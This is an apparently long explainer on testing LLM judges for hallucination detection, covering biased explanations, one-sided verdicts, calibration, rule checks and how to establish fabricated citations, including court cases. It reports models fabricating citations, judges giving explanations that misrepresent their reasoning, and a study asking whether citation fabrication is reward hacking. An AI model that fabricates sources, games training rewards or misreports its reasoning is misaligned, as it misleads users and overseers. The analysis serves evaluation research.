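The evidence about explanations is weaker. The paper reports that explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when the verdict stayed the same. Under its formula, a change that large would mean that the two explanations were close to opposites, which is unlikely for two comments on the same summaries. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold. The result is clearer for a test in which the researchers rewrote one summary in a more assertive tone without changing its facts. In that test, 48% to 67% of the judges' explanations used language that matched the tone, for instance by treating certainty as precision.

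The proposed remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, makes the judge commit to its evidence before it can state a preference:

1. The judge writes notes on each criterion, such as accuracy, and quotes the passages behind them. It gives no scores or verdict.
2. The program locks the notes, and the judge scores each summary from them alone.
3. The scores determine the verdict, and the justification must refer to the locked notes.

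With this method, the judges called ties in 82% to 94% of comparisons, whether or not they saw labels, and revised only 5% to 22% of verdicts when the labels changed. Telling the judges to work through the same criteria without locking the evidence was much less effective. They called ties in 71% to 84% of comparisons without labels, but in only 8% to 22% when they saw the "true" labels.

Since nearly all the pairs were ties, a judge that answered "tie" every time would have done even better. The study therefore can't show whether a judge using locked evidence would still detect a real difference. It also covers only pairs of summaries and small, older judges, and reports no confidence intervals.

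*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges change their verdicts when, and only when, the correct verdict changes. Seven judges decided whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The researchers edited each claim in ways that kept its meaning and in ways that changed the correct verdict, and human annotators confirmed that the second kind of edit did so. With decision thresholds set to keep verdicts stable, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that preserved meaning, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. They were worse at noticing when a claim was stated more firmly than when it was extended to more situations. A hallucination judge with the same weakness might miss an answer that drops a hedge from the reference text.

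Developers can adapt the locking step to hallucination checks by having the judge quote the claim and the closest reference sentences before it gives a verdict. The test set should include pairs of answers that differ in one decisive fact, such as a two-year or three-year warranty, and pairs that differ only in tone.

### One-sided verdicts on conflicting evidence

A reference can contain conflicting statements. If the heater manual gives a two-year warranty on one page and a three-year warranty on another, a careful report would note the conflict instead of calling the three-year claim supported or contradicted.

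Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave judges 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset, AVeriTeC, labels as having conflicting evidence. The judges received the evidence that the dataset's annotators had collected, so they did not have to search for anything. They could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. All four judges sometimes chose a side:

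| Judge | One-sided verdicts on conflicting claims | Conflict recognised when asked afresh | Opposing evidence already in the judge's own list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | Test not valid | 13 of 37 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 29 of 44 | 18 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 28 of 45 | 23 of 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | Test not valid | 27 of 58 |

These rates came from a prompt that included a detailed description of the "conflicting" label, an instruction not to reduce a conflict to one side, and three worked examples. With a neutral prompt that only briefly defined the four labels, the rates rose to between 59% and 64%.

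One of the claims was "face masks cause hypoxia". The evidence generally refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three earlier judges refuted the claim with an average confidence of 0.96. A reader who saw only the verdict and the score would not have learned about the qualification.

Xu then tested whether the judges had failed to detect the conflict. In a new conversation, Xu gave each judge the same claim and evidence, without its earlier verdict, and asked whether the evidence contained material support and material refutation, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 identified the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had taken a side. They reported a conflict in only 7.5% and 11.6% of cases, respectively, where the evidence was one-sided and their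 verdict had been correct. The other two judges identified too few of the conflicts they had reported earlier for Xu to draw a conclusion about them.

This question draws attention to conflict, so a "yes" shows that the judge could find the opposing evidence, but not that it considered that evidence the first time. The last column of the table avoids this problem because it comes from a separate experiment in which each judge listed the evidence for and against the claim before giving a verdict with the list in view. When GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 took a side on a conflicting claim, they had usually listed evidence against that side, so a reader would have learned more from their lists than from their verdicts alone.

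Making the list first reduced one-sided verdicts for three of the four judges. One of them, GPT-5.6 Terra, gave 17 fewer one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims but also reported 11 more conflicts where the dataset has none.

Nobody has independently confirmed the dataset's "conflicting" labels. Xu began a check but stopped after two reviewers had labelled 20 claims. The reviewers agreed on only 10, and there was no claim that both considered a conflict that should stand. Some of the one-sided verdicts may therefore be reasonable, and the percentages measure disagreement with the dataset's labels, not confirmed mistakes.

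The judges also gave a one-sided verdict 9% to 29% of the time on 35 claims that the dataset labels as having insufficient evidence. The equivalent error in a hallucination check is to report a claim as supported or contradicted when the reference text doesn't address it.

### Errors that pass without comment

A judge may accept a wrong answer without reporting any doubt. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tests this with 48 internet standards that newer documents have replaced. Each wrong answer cites the old standard for a date after it was replaced. The judge sees the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, minus any sentence that announces the replacement. In some runs it also sees a line from an amendment record.

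The researchers deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts only | Texts and faulty record | Misses without any comment | Texts, faulty record and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 23 of 23 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 15 of 15 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 13 of 15 | 17 |
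| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 24 of 24 | 5 |

All four judges caught fewer errors when they had the record, even though they still had the texts, and they did not comment on most of the errors they missed. Changing the record's line from "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, helped them catch few of those errors again. Warning them that the record was incomplete helped three judges catch most of them, but it also brought back false alarms. With the warning, GPT-5.5 wrongly reported a replacement for 8 of the 48 documents that a newer document had only updated, compared with none when it had the record without the warning.

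The judges' reply format gave them no way to report that the record and the texts disagreed, so the researchers added one in a follow-up run. Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 errors, which suggests that the format was the reason it had passed some of them without comment. GPT-5.5 used it twice, Gemma three times, and Claude never. Such an option is easy to add, but developers need to test whether the judge uses it.

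The study counts an error as caught only if the judge gives the right reason, that the document was replaced. In a pilot, Gemini saw only the citation and objected to all 24 wrong answers, but it gave the right reason for just 11. When it had both texts, it objected to 22 of 48 correct answers that cited the newer document, and none of those objections was about replacement. Counting every objection would have made Gemini look better at catching errors in the pilot and far worse at accepting correct answers.

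The results come from one collection of technical documents and a small number of errors. They also do not show whether the judges noticed the discrepancy and deferred to the record, or never noticed it.

### What a confidence score should mean

*Jagged Judges* (2026) lists three common ways to obtain a judge's confidence: asking the judge for a number, asking the same question several times and counting how often the verdict recurs, or reading the probability the model gave to the word it chose as its verdict. Repeating the question takes more compute and also tends to give overconfident scores.

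The third method fails when the judge writes its reasoning before the verdict, because the reasoning has already determined the verdict. Xu measured the probability of the verdict word in 279 verdicts by gpt-oss-120b, and it was never below 0.99998, including in 57 one-sided verdicts on claims labelled conflicting.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) defines p as the probability that an answer is hallucinated, and confidence in the verdict as the larger of p and 1 − p. If p is 0.1, the verdict is that the answer is not hallucinated, with 90% confidence. A developer who mistakes p for the confidence will distrust one of the judge's most confident verdicts.

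Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the judge is right, so that about 80% of verdicts with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. A reliability table tests this:

1. Collect verdicts that people have checked.
2. Group them by the judge's stated confidence.
3. In each group, compare the average confidence with the share of verdicts that were correct.

Here is a constructed table for 200 flags raised by one judge.

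| Stated confidence | Flags | Average confidence | Correct flags | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.69 | 20 | 0.62 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| 0.70–0.89 | 40 | 0.82 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 0.90–1.00 | 140 | 0.96 | 112 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

This judge is overconfident. When it reports about 96% confidence in a flag, it is right 80% of the time.

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the table to one number by averaging the gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

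ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of verdicts in group m and n is the total. For the table, this gives (20 × 0.02 + 40 × 0.12 + 140 × 0.16)/200 = 0.138. Liu and colleagues use the same formula with ten groups of equal width.

A low ECE does not make a score useful. The judge in the table was right on 152 of 200 flags, or 76%. If it had reported a confidence of 0.76 every time, its ECE would have been zero, but the score would not have helped anyone decide which flags to check. One number that measures this is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The three groups give this judge only 0.58.

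A table based on few labelled verdicts is also imprecise. With 20 flags in the lowest group, the true share correct could easily be 20 points higher or lower than the measured share. ECE depends on how the verdicts are grouped, so it is better to publish the table with it.

### How well judges' confidence performs

Liu and colleagues tested five decision models and one general language model, gpt-6-sol, on 9,852 items covering five kinds of hallucination. The decision models were overconfident, most of them mildly, and the GPT-6 models were more so. Confidence only moderately separated right verdicts from wrong ones, but it was still of some use. When other decision models judged the items on which the best one was least confident, balanced accuracy rose by 1.9 to 3.3 points on three of the five kinds, although the researchers chose the cut-offs on the same items they used for scoring.

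A detector can also be better calibrated than others but worse at detecting hallucinations. *HalluScan* (2026) compares hallucination detectors. The best-calibrated one had an ECE of 0.083 after its scores were corrected, but ranked fourth of six at separating hallucinated from sound answers. An entailment detector ranked higher but had an ECE of 0.368, with about 74% of its scores between 0.9 and 1.0 regardless of the true label.

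A judge can be well calibrated on easy cases and still be confident when it is wrong on hard ones. Xu's panel of three judges had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.07 on claims with one-sided evidence. Its average confidence was 0.933 when it correctly took a side and 0.902 when it took a side on a claim with conflicting evidence. Rejecting one-sided verdicts with confidence below 0.90 would have removed 12 of the 28 errors on conflicting evidence, but also 13 of the 78 correct verdicts.

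Good calibration on one task also does not carry over to another. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked judges for the probability that an answer was correct, on eight tasks that ranged from arithmetic to summarisation. They scored these probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). Their eight main judges, all small open models, averaged 0.414, which is worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 0.5.

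A developer can correct such scores with a little labelled data. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by a constant T. If T is 2, a score of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1). When Afrin and Shihab fitted T with 16 labelled answers from the task in question, the correction did harm in 9% of cases, compared with 34% when they fitted it on a different task. Temperature scaling can bring the scores closer to how often the judge is right, but it leaves their order unchanged, so it can't make them better at picking out the wrong verdicts.

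Checking a judge's verdict against other models does not reliably catch confident errors either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a decision model made 84 confident errors, and the median verdict of three language models matched its wrong answer on 73 of them.

### Rules a program can apply to the verdict

If a judge labels each piece of evidence as well as giving a verdict, a program can check whether the labels and the verdict agree. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which they did not. A false claim stated that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The system retrieved a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. In its reasoning, the judge concluded that the claim was refuted, and it labelled the sentence as refuting the claim, but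 it gave the verdict "supported".

The researchers' system checks each of the judge's verdicts against four rules. If a verdict breaks any of them, the system changes it to "not enough information". The researchers tested the rules on 293 claims from three fact-checking datasets, using a 9-billion-parameter judge and small collections of evidence that nearly always contained what the judge needed.

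| Rule | What it requires | Verdicts changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | At least one passage that the judge marked, with confidence of 0.6 or more, as pointing the same way as its verdict | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Coverage | For "supported", the judge's own statement that the evidence covers the claim | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict | The verdict "conflicting" if, and only if, the judge marked passages on both sides | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
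| Attribution | For claims with words such as "said" or "declared", a second model call that confirms who said what and when | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

The rules turned ten right verdicts into wrong ones and five wrong verdicts into right ones. The net loss came from AVeriTeC, where correct verdicts dropped from 71 to 65 out of 100. The rules reduced the number of correct AVeriTeC verdicts by six to nine in each of 13 versions of the system's search stage.

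Most of the damage came from the attribution rule, which a keyword triggers, and none came from the conflict rule. The attribution rule blocked a correct verdict on the claim that Milwaukee County's first coronavirus case "had been declared" by a certain date, although the claim was not about anyone's statement. It also treated "states" as a verb in "35% of revenue goes to states".

The stance rule detected the contradiction in the Labor Day case, but replacing the verdict with "not enough information" left the answer wrong, as it did for four other claims. In all five cases, a program that took the verdict from the judge's passage labels would have given the correct verdict.

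Pavlíček and colleagues also ran ten judges on identical evidence, without the attribution rule. Eight of them gave a total of 27 verdicts that contradicted their own passage labels, and in 19 of those cases the labels pointed to the correct verdict. The rules changed 114 verdicts, making 57 right ones wrong and 22 wrong ones right. For individual judges, the net effect ranged from a gain of four correct verdicts to a loss of 15. The judge that lost 15 often gave a correct "supported" verdict but reported that the evidence covered too little of the claim, so the coverage rule rejected the verdict.

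The researchers had used the 293 claims while developing their system, so the exact figures may not hold for new claims. The variation between judges is reason enough to test a rule on labelled examples before letting it change verdicts. Until then, a developer can have the program mark the inconsistent report and send it to a person. For a hallucination judge, these checks would be easy to automate:

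- a report of a contradiction quotes the reference sentence that conflicts with the claim;
- a report that a claim is absent does not also quote a sentence that supports it;
- the overall verdict matches the verdicts on the individual claims.

### Why explanations are still worth having

An explanation can be useful even if it did not produce the verdict. Suppose a judge flags the three-year warranty because a label biased it against the answer, and only afterward finds the manual's sentence about two years and quotes it as the reason. The explanation misrepresents how the judge reached its verdict, but a reviewer can still confirm the error by checking that the sentence is in the manual and that the answer conflicts with it.

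The studies above give this defence some support. Judges' passage labels were often right when their verdicts contradicted them, and their lists often contained evidence that their verdicts did not reflect. Xu also tested whether a breakdown of the evidence could help a reviewer decide what to read first. A separate model call split each claim into parts and marked the evidence for each part as supporting, refuting, mixed or insufficient. The task was to find, among 344 one-sided verdicts, the cases that the dataset labels as conflicting. When a program ranked the verdicts by the judges' confidence alone, the top fifth contained 31% of these cases. Adding the breakdown to the ranking raised this to 42%.

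Reviewers can rely on a judge's explanation only where they can check it, for example when it gives a quotation with its location or a sum with its working. A statement that the answer "seems unreliable" gives them nothing to check, however well the judge words it. An explanation can also mislead by omission. If a manual gives two warranty terms and the judge quotes only one, the reviewer will confirm the quotation and may never see the other term. It therefore helps reviewers to search the reference before reading the judge's explanation.

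## What it takes to establish fabrication

The judge model flagged the safety standard EN 60335 in the heater answer as invented. Comparing the answer with the manual can't settle this, because the standard could exist even if the manual doesn't mention it.

### Four levels of finding

The evidence behind a report of invented content can support one of four findings:

| Finding | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
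|---|---|---|
| Absent from the reference | The full reference, searched for the claim and its paraphrases | Whether another text given to the model contains it |
| Absent from everything the system received | The whole prompt, earlier messages, retrieved passages and tool results | Whether it exists; the model may have learned it in training |
| Not found in a search of known coverage | The sources searched, the queries, the date, and a list of what those sources leave out | Whether it exists outside that coverage |
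| Shown not to exist | A complete register with no such entry, or confirmation from the body that would have issued it | Who or what made it up |

The second finding is about the model's inputs, and the last two are about the world. If a customer pastes a non-existent court case into a question and the model repeats it, the case is in the model's input but does not exist. The model can also add a real standard from memory that is not in the input.

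A judge that sees only the answer and the reference can establish at most the first finding. A judge with web search can establish findings up to the third, as long as it records where it looked. Only the fourth finding justifies the word "fabricated" in the strict sense.

### What a failed search is worth

One matching record is enough to show that a cited work exists, provided it is a record of the same work. The value of a failed search depends on how likely the search was to find the work if it existed. Let π be the share of cited works that are real and c the probability that the search finds a real one. If the search never matches a work that does not exist, the probability that a work it failed to find is nevertheless real is:

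π(1 − c) / [π(1 − c) + (1 − π)]

Suppose 88% of the citations in a collection are real. If an index covers half of all real works, a citation missing from it has a 79% chance of being real. With 90% coverage the chance is 42%, and with 99% coverage it is 7%. A second index helps only if it covers works that the first lacks, and indexes often copy records from one another.

Index coverage also varies by field. Academic indexes do not cover US case law, for example, so failing to find a court decision in them is no evidence that it was fabricated.

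### A two-step test for non-existence

Citations are the best-studied case because publishers, libraries and courts keep records of what exists. In the most detailed recent study, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested twelve versions of open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. The answers contained 40,840 citations.

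A third of the questions asked about works that do not exist, so Naboulsi had to make sure that each made-up work had no real counterpart. Every candidate went through two steps:

1. A program compared its title with those in four databases: Crossref, OpenAlex, PubMed and CourtListener, a collection of US court decisions. The comparison tolerated up to three single-character edits, and any partial match ruled the candidate out.
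2. A language model called SPECTER compared the candidate's meaning with the top five results of a title search. It expresses similarity as a cosine, where 1 means the same direction in its numerical representation of meaning. A cosine of 0.85 or more with any result ruled the candidate out.

Naboulsi tested the second step on 30 pairs of near-duplicates, and it caught all of them. Their lowest cosine similarity was 0.912, well above the threshold. The step also wrongly rejected three of six pairs of papers that were related but different. When choosing made-up works, this error is safer than missing a duplicate, because it discards a usable candidate instead of admitting a work that exists.

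The test could also screen citations in a model's answer, but a close match would then mean that the cited work may exist under slightly different details and that a person should check. Many fake citations would produce close matches, since plausible fake titles tend to resemble real ones. If neither step finds anything close, that is still only a failed search, and how strongly it suggests fabrication depends on the coverage of the sources searched. Naboulsi left state courts out of the study because CourtListener lacks many of their unreported decisions, so a made-up state case could have turned out to be real.

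### When a wrong detail makes a work non-existent

Citations often contain errors without being inventions, so any count of fabrications needs a rule for telling them apart. Naboulsi's rule depends on whether the citation still identifies one real work:

| What is wrong with the citation | Naboulsi's label |
|---|---|
| Right title and authors, wrong year or journal | Real, with faulty details |
| Dead link, but the other details identify one work | Real, with faulty details |
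| Real title combined with the authors of a different real work | Fabricated |
| Real case name combined with the wrong volume or page of the law reports | Fabricated |

The third row describes a work that nobody wrote, even though each half of the citation is genuine. Calling the fourth row fabrication is harder to defend. A lawyer who mistypes a page number has made an error in a real citation, and a reader could still find the case by name. Because the case exists, the citation isn't fabricated under the strict definition. Naboulsi concedes that critics could call this part of the scheme arbitrary. Anyone who uses this rule should count mixed-up details separately from works that don't exist, since readers will take "fabricated" to mean that the work doesn't exist.

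### How well a searching judge did

Naboulsi checked the citations in two stages. A program first looked each one up in five databases and labelled it real, fabricated or unverifiable. A judge model that could search the web and open pages then reviewed the 31,980 citations that the program had not confirmed. If the judge labelled a citation real or fabricated, that label replaced the program's; otherwise the program's label stood.

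Naboulsi also labelled two samples by hand, without seeing the judge's verdicts:

| | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 50, from a pilot | 150, from the main study, with extra fabrications |
| Database lookup alone | 46% correct | Not reported |
| Lookup and judge | 96% correct | 71.9% correct |
| Answering "real" every time | 88% correct | 54.6% correct |

The first column shows that database lookup alone is a poor test. Most of the 50 citations were real, and the program could not distinguish nonexistent works from real ones missing from its databases. Adding the judge corrected most of these errors. But the sample had only six fabrications, so the full system beat always answering "real" by just four citations, a margin that could be due to chance (p = 0.125).

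The second sample was a better test, and the combined system clearly beat the trivial strategy on it. The system caught 57 of the 73 fabrications, and 57 of the 73 citations it called fabricated really were, so its precision and recall for fabrication were both 78.1%. Precision would be lower where fabrications are rarer. The samples came from different models and the second had stricter labelling conditions, so the drop from 96% to 71.9% does not mean the system got worse.

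### Real works called fabricated

The judge was much more reliable when it called a citation real than when it called one fabricated. In the second sample, it was right about 43 of the 45 citations that it had declared real, overruling the program. It was right about 48 of 60 citations that it called fabricated, an error rate of one in five. If that rate held for the roughly 13,700 citations that it called fabricated in the main run, about 2,700 of them would be real works.

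The system's missed fabrications had a different source. Naboulsi had accepted every citation that the database program confirmed, without sending it to the judge. A hand check of 20 of these citations found 8 fabrications, half of all those the system missed in the second sample. This can happen when a citation has the identifier of a different real work, so a lookup finds a record and a careless match accepts it.

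Naboulsi then had the judge review 6,852 citations that the program had confirmed, and the judge labeled 26.8% of them fabricated. Correcting for these raised the share of citing answers with at least one fabrication from 50.6% to 56.3%. Because the correction relies on the same judge, it probably also counts some real citations as fabricated.

### Pages and records out of reach

A judge can't verify a work if it can't open the page. In the review of 6,852 citations, the judge returned "unverifiable" for 188. A keyword search of its reasoning found mentions of refused access, such as a publisher's site blocking it, in 45 of those cases. The true number may be higher, because the search misses cases where the judge was blocked but didn't record it. The problem was worst for medical citations, many of which lead to paywalled journals.

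With legal citations, the judge may have made the opposite error and passed some that Naboulsi's own rule counts as fabricated. The judge had no access to CourtListener, although the lookup program did. Of the citations it judged, it called 57% of the legal ones real, compared with 34% of the academic and 27% of the medical ones. It settled nearly half of the legal ones after a single lookup, and 90% of those verdicts were "real". One web search may confirm that a case with that name exists without confirming the volume and page.

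Anyone using a judge model that searches for sources should have it report "could not open the source" separately from "searched and found nothing", because failing to open a source gives no reason to suspect the citation.

### Verdicts that shifted during the run

The judge's verdicts also changed while it worked through the citations. Naboulsi divided the run into three stages according to how much checking the judge reported:

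| Stage | Citations | No checking reported | Real | Fabricated | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16,500 | 1.6% | 46.4% | 36.9% | 16.7% |
| Second | 7,500 | 12.9% | 37.1% | 49.1% | 13.8% |
| Third | 7,980 | 1.1% | 43.2% | 49.8% | 7.1% |

The mix of models, question types and prompts was nearly the same in each stage, so the citations do not explain the change. Skipped checks don't explain it either, because even among citations the judge reported checking, the share it called fabricated rose from 37% to 52% between the first and second stages. In the third stage, the judge checked as often as in the first, but its verdicts stayed harsh. Naboulsi could not find the cause.

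In a follow-up test, Naboulsi sent 250 citations from the first stage back to the judge with exactly the same prompts. Of these, 29 changed from "unverifiable" to "fabricated", and only 3 moved the other way. Verdicts of "real" hardly changed. This suggests that the earlier change occurred mainly between failing to find a work and declaring that it does not exist, the distinction that matters most in an accusation.

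The shift did not measurably distort Naboulsi's comparisons between prompts, though the tests could have missed a small effect. It would matter more to a developer who tracks a fabrication rate from week to week, because a rise might come from a change in the judge. The developer can check for this by sending the judge the same labelled sample at regular intervals. Recording the time of each verdict also helps, but Naboulsi's files do not include these times.

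Naboulsi made all the hand labels in the study, so there is no measure of how often a second person would have agreed. Naboulsi notes that a second annotator would need to know how to trace a citation in the federal law reports, or the disagreements would reflect inexperience. A more basic limit is that a person who labels a citation "fabricated" also relies on a failed search, so the hand labels used to test the judge have some of the same weakness as the judge.

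### How courts establish that a case is fictitious

Courts have two advantages over a judge model that uses search. They have access to good records of their own decisions, and they can demand an explanation from the person who cited the case.

A legal citation gives a precise location. For example, "322 Neb. 892" means page 892 of volume 322 of the Nebraska reports. If a different case occupies that page, the citation is wrong. The court or the opposing lawyer can then search for the case by name, court and date to rule out a simple mistake. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about AI-generated errors, summarises several such disputes. In a procurement case involving the firm Raven, the US Government Accountability Office found reference numbers in its own format that matched no decision it had issued. Because the office was checking its own numbering,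 this comes close to proving that the cited decisions don't exist. In *Garner v. Kadince*, the opposing side showed that a cited case was in no official database and appeared only in ChatGPT's output.

The citation "322 Neb. 892" belongs to *State v. Smith*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the court found two fictitious cases in a lawyer's brief for a criminal appeal. The lawyer acknowledged that neither case existed and admitted not checking them properly. The court struck the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel.

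An admission like this provides evidence that a search can't, because the person with the strongest reason to produce the case has conceded that there is no case to produce. A reader of a model's answer can likewise ask for a copy of the cited document. Asking the model to confirm that the document exists is a much weaker test, since the model may fabricate something else to support the first fabrication.

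A search hit for a case's name is evidence that the case exists only if it leads to that case's own decision. When a court rejects a fictitious case, its decision usually includes the case's name, so later searches for the name will find the rejecting court's decision. For this reason, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how legal research services represent hallucinated authorities.

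### What the case counts include

Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Charlotin's database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, which Charlotin attributes largely to better models and tools.

The total does not measure how often AI invents legal authorities. Charlotin includes a case only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, with some exceptions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The total therefore omits fake citations that nobody noticed. Coverage is also uneven, because court records are easier to obtain in some countries than in others. The legal-AI company Vaquill (2026) counted 1,492 US cases among the 2,184 that the database listed on 10 October.

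Some trackers count suspected and confirmed cases together. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, which reached 100 UK cases in October 2026, includes both. Barrister Magazine's *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority* warns that AI use has not been confirmed in every suspected case.

### Invention and misattribution

A citation to a real work can still mislead if the work does not say what the answer claims. This is misattribution, and it takes different evidence to establish than fabrication does, because someone has to open the work and read the relevant part. Charlotin's database codes the two faults separately. For *Blanes v. Stellers Jay Academy*, a Canadian case from May 2026, it lists two fabricated cases and one misrepresented case.

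The legal benchmark by Zhou and colleagues makes a similar distinction. It has separate labels for a statute or case that does not exist, a real source wrongly applied, and a citation to the wrong paragraph of a real source. The user should delete a citation to a nonexistent source, rethink an argument that misapplies a real one, and correct a wrong paragraph reference.

Reported rates often combine these faults. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026), a law graduate checked every law and precedent that three older models cited in 189 exam answers. The graduate marked 295 of 441 mentions of precedents (66.9%) and 381 of 2,575 mentions of laws (14.8%) as hallucinated. A mention counted as hallucinated if its name or number did not match a real source, or if it misquoted a real one. The share of invented precedents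 is therefore at most 66.9% and could be much lower.

Naboulsi's study has the opposite gap. Its scheme included a label for real works cited for claims they do not contain, but the judge never used it. Such errors are common elsewhere, so it is more likely that the judge did not check for them than that the models made none. The study's figures are best read as rates of non-existent works only.

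Misattribution can also involve people. Hobbs and Hinson describe an AI-drafted message that credited a lawyer with an appeal court decision. The lawyer had written about the case but had not argued it. Looking up the lawyer and the decision separately would have found both but missed the error.

### Where the content came from

Showing that a cited work does not exist does not establish how the citation got into the text. In *State v. Smith*, the lawyer told the court that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" the section with the fictitious cases, but could not explain where they came from. The court did not decide how they got there. Newsroom America points out that the denial does not prove that AI was not used. The firm Axis Intelligence nevertheless included the case among the 48 documented AI incidents in its tracker and listed generative AI as the system involved,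 though the entry accurately reported the denial.

Courts often infer AI use from the error itself. In *United States v. Hayes*, according to Charlotin's summary, the lawyer denied using AI, but the court inferred it from the hallmarks of the fake case. Charlotin's database records the tool as "Implied" when the court suspects AI and no party has confessed to using it, according to his definition as quoted in Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*. The inference is often reasonable, since people rarely invent detailed case citations by hand. But it is weaker than the finding that the case does not exist, and it does not identify the model responsible.

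The Raven dispute shows how hard it can be to trace a false citation to its origin. The company's representative had used public tools, AI platforms and secondary summaries, and the resulting citations were a mix of fabricated and misattributed ones. An AI tool could have repeated a false reference from one of the summaries rather than inventing it.

To say that a particular model introduced something, an investigator needs its full input and output, and should search for the item in each of these places:

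- the user's messages, including pasted text and attached files;
- the system prompt, which the developer writes and users may not see;
- earlier turns of the conversation and any stored memory;
- retrieved passages, including parts that the application cut before display;
- the requests sent to tools and everything the tools returned;
- edits that a person or another program made to the answer afterwards.

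If the item is in the input, the model repeated it rather than fabricating it. The user may still want to know why the model didn't question the item, but failing to question it is a different failure. If a tool returned the correct case and the answer gives another, the model misread the result. Zhou and colleagues separately label misread tool results, wrong tool requests and faulty memory across turns. Their judge reads the agent's whole record because these errors can't be distinguished from the final answer alone.

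If the item appears in the model's unedited output but nowhere in the complete input, the model introduced it. The model may still have learned the item from training data that contained the same error. Few people outside the developer can check that, so the evidence usually supports only the claim that the model introduced a non-existent case.

### Whether the model knew

Some reports describe the model as lying or making something up on purpose. Logs of the input and output can't establish this, because it requires evidence that the model distinguished the real from the invented and supplied the invented item anyway. It would be relevant if the model wrote in its reasoning that it had no source and then gave one, but a model's stated reasons don't always match what produced its answer.

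Naboulsi trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal activity of one model, Tülu-3-8B. A probe trained to tell true statements from false ones scored 0.947 on that task, where 0.5 is chance. On the model's citations, it scored 0.434, no better than probes trained on shuffled labels. A second probe, trained directly on citations, scored 0.886 on citations from questions not used in its training.

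The model's internal activity therefore differs between real and fabricated citations. This does not show that the model recognises the fabricated ones as false. The difference might reflect familiarity, since real titles are more likely to have appeared in the training data. The general truth probe's failure also gives no support to the idea that the model treats its fabricated citations as it treats false statements. The test used a compressed copy of one small model, so it is weak evidence about larger ones.

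Experiments on incentives face a similar problem. Naboulsi compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the post-trained models, asking for at least two citations raised the share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34% to 74%, while asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised it only to 45%. Training may have rewarded answers that appear well sourced, a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a stand-in for the real goal. But a model that simply follows instructions would also produce citations on request, even if it had none to give. Answers with more citations also have more chances to include a fake one, which explains part of the rise.

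Naboulsi answers the title's question "possibly, but not proven", because the study did not change the reward during training. Naboulsi does not claim that any model intended to deceive. A judge that sees only an answer and a reference has far less evidence than Naboulsi had, so readers should disregard words such as "deliberately" in the judge's report.

### Settling the heater complaint

The judge's complaint about EN 60335 can now be divided into separate statements, each with its own test:

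| Statement | What would settle it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The manual page does not mention the standard | Reading the page | True |
| The standard does not exist | The catalogue of CENELEC, the European body that issues it | False; EN 60335 is the European version of the international standard IEC 60335 |
| The X200 does not meet the standard | A test report on the X200 | Open |
| The model had no source for its claim | The full prompt, retrieved passages and tool results | Open |
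| The model knew that its claim was false | Proof that the claim is false, then evidence about the model itself | Nothing supports it |

The simplest way to settle the third row is to ask the manufacturer for its declaration of conformity or a certificate, then confirm with the test laboratory that the document is genuine. The document should name the X200, the part of the standard that covers room heaters, and the edition of that part. A certificate for the older X100 would not settle the row, and an answer based on one would be a misattribution. Failing to find a certificate in one laboratory's register would not show that the heater fails to meet the standard, because another laboratory might have tested it.

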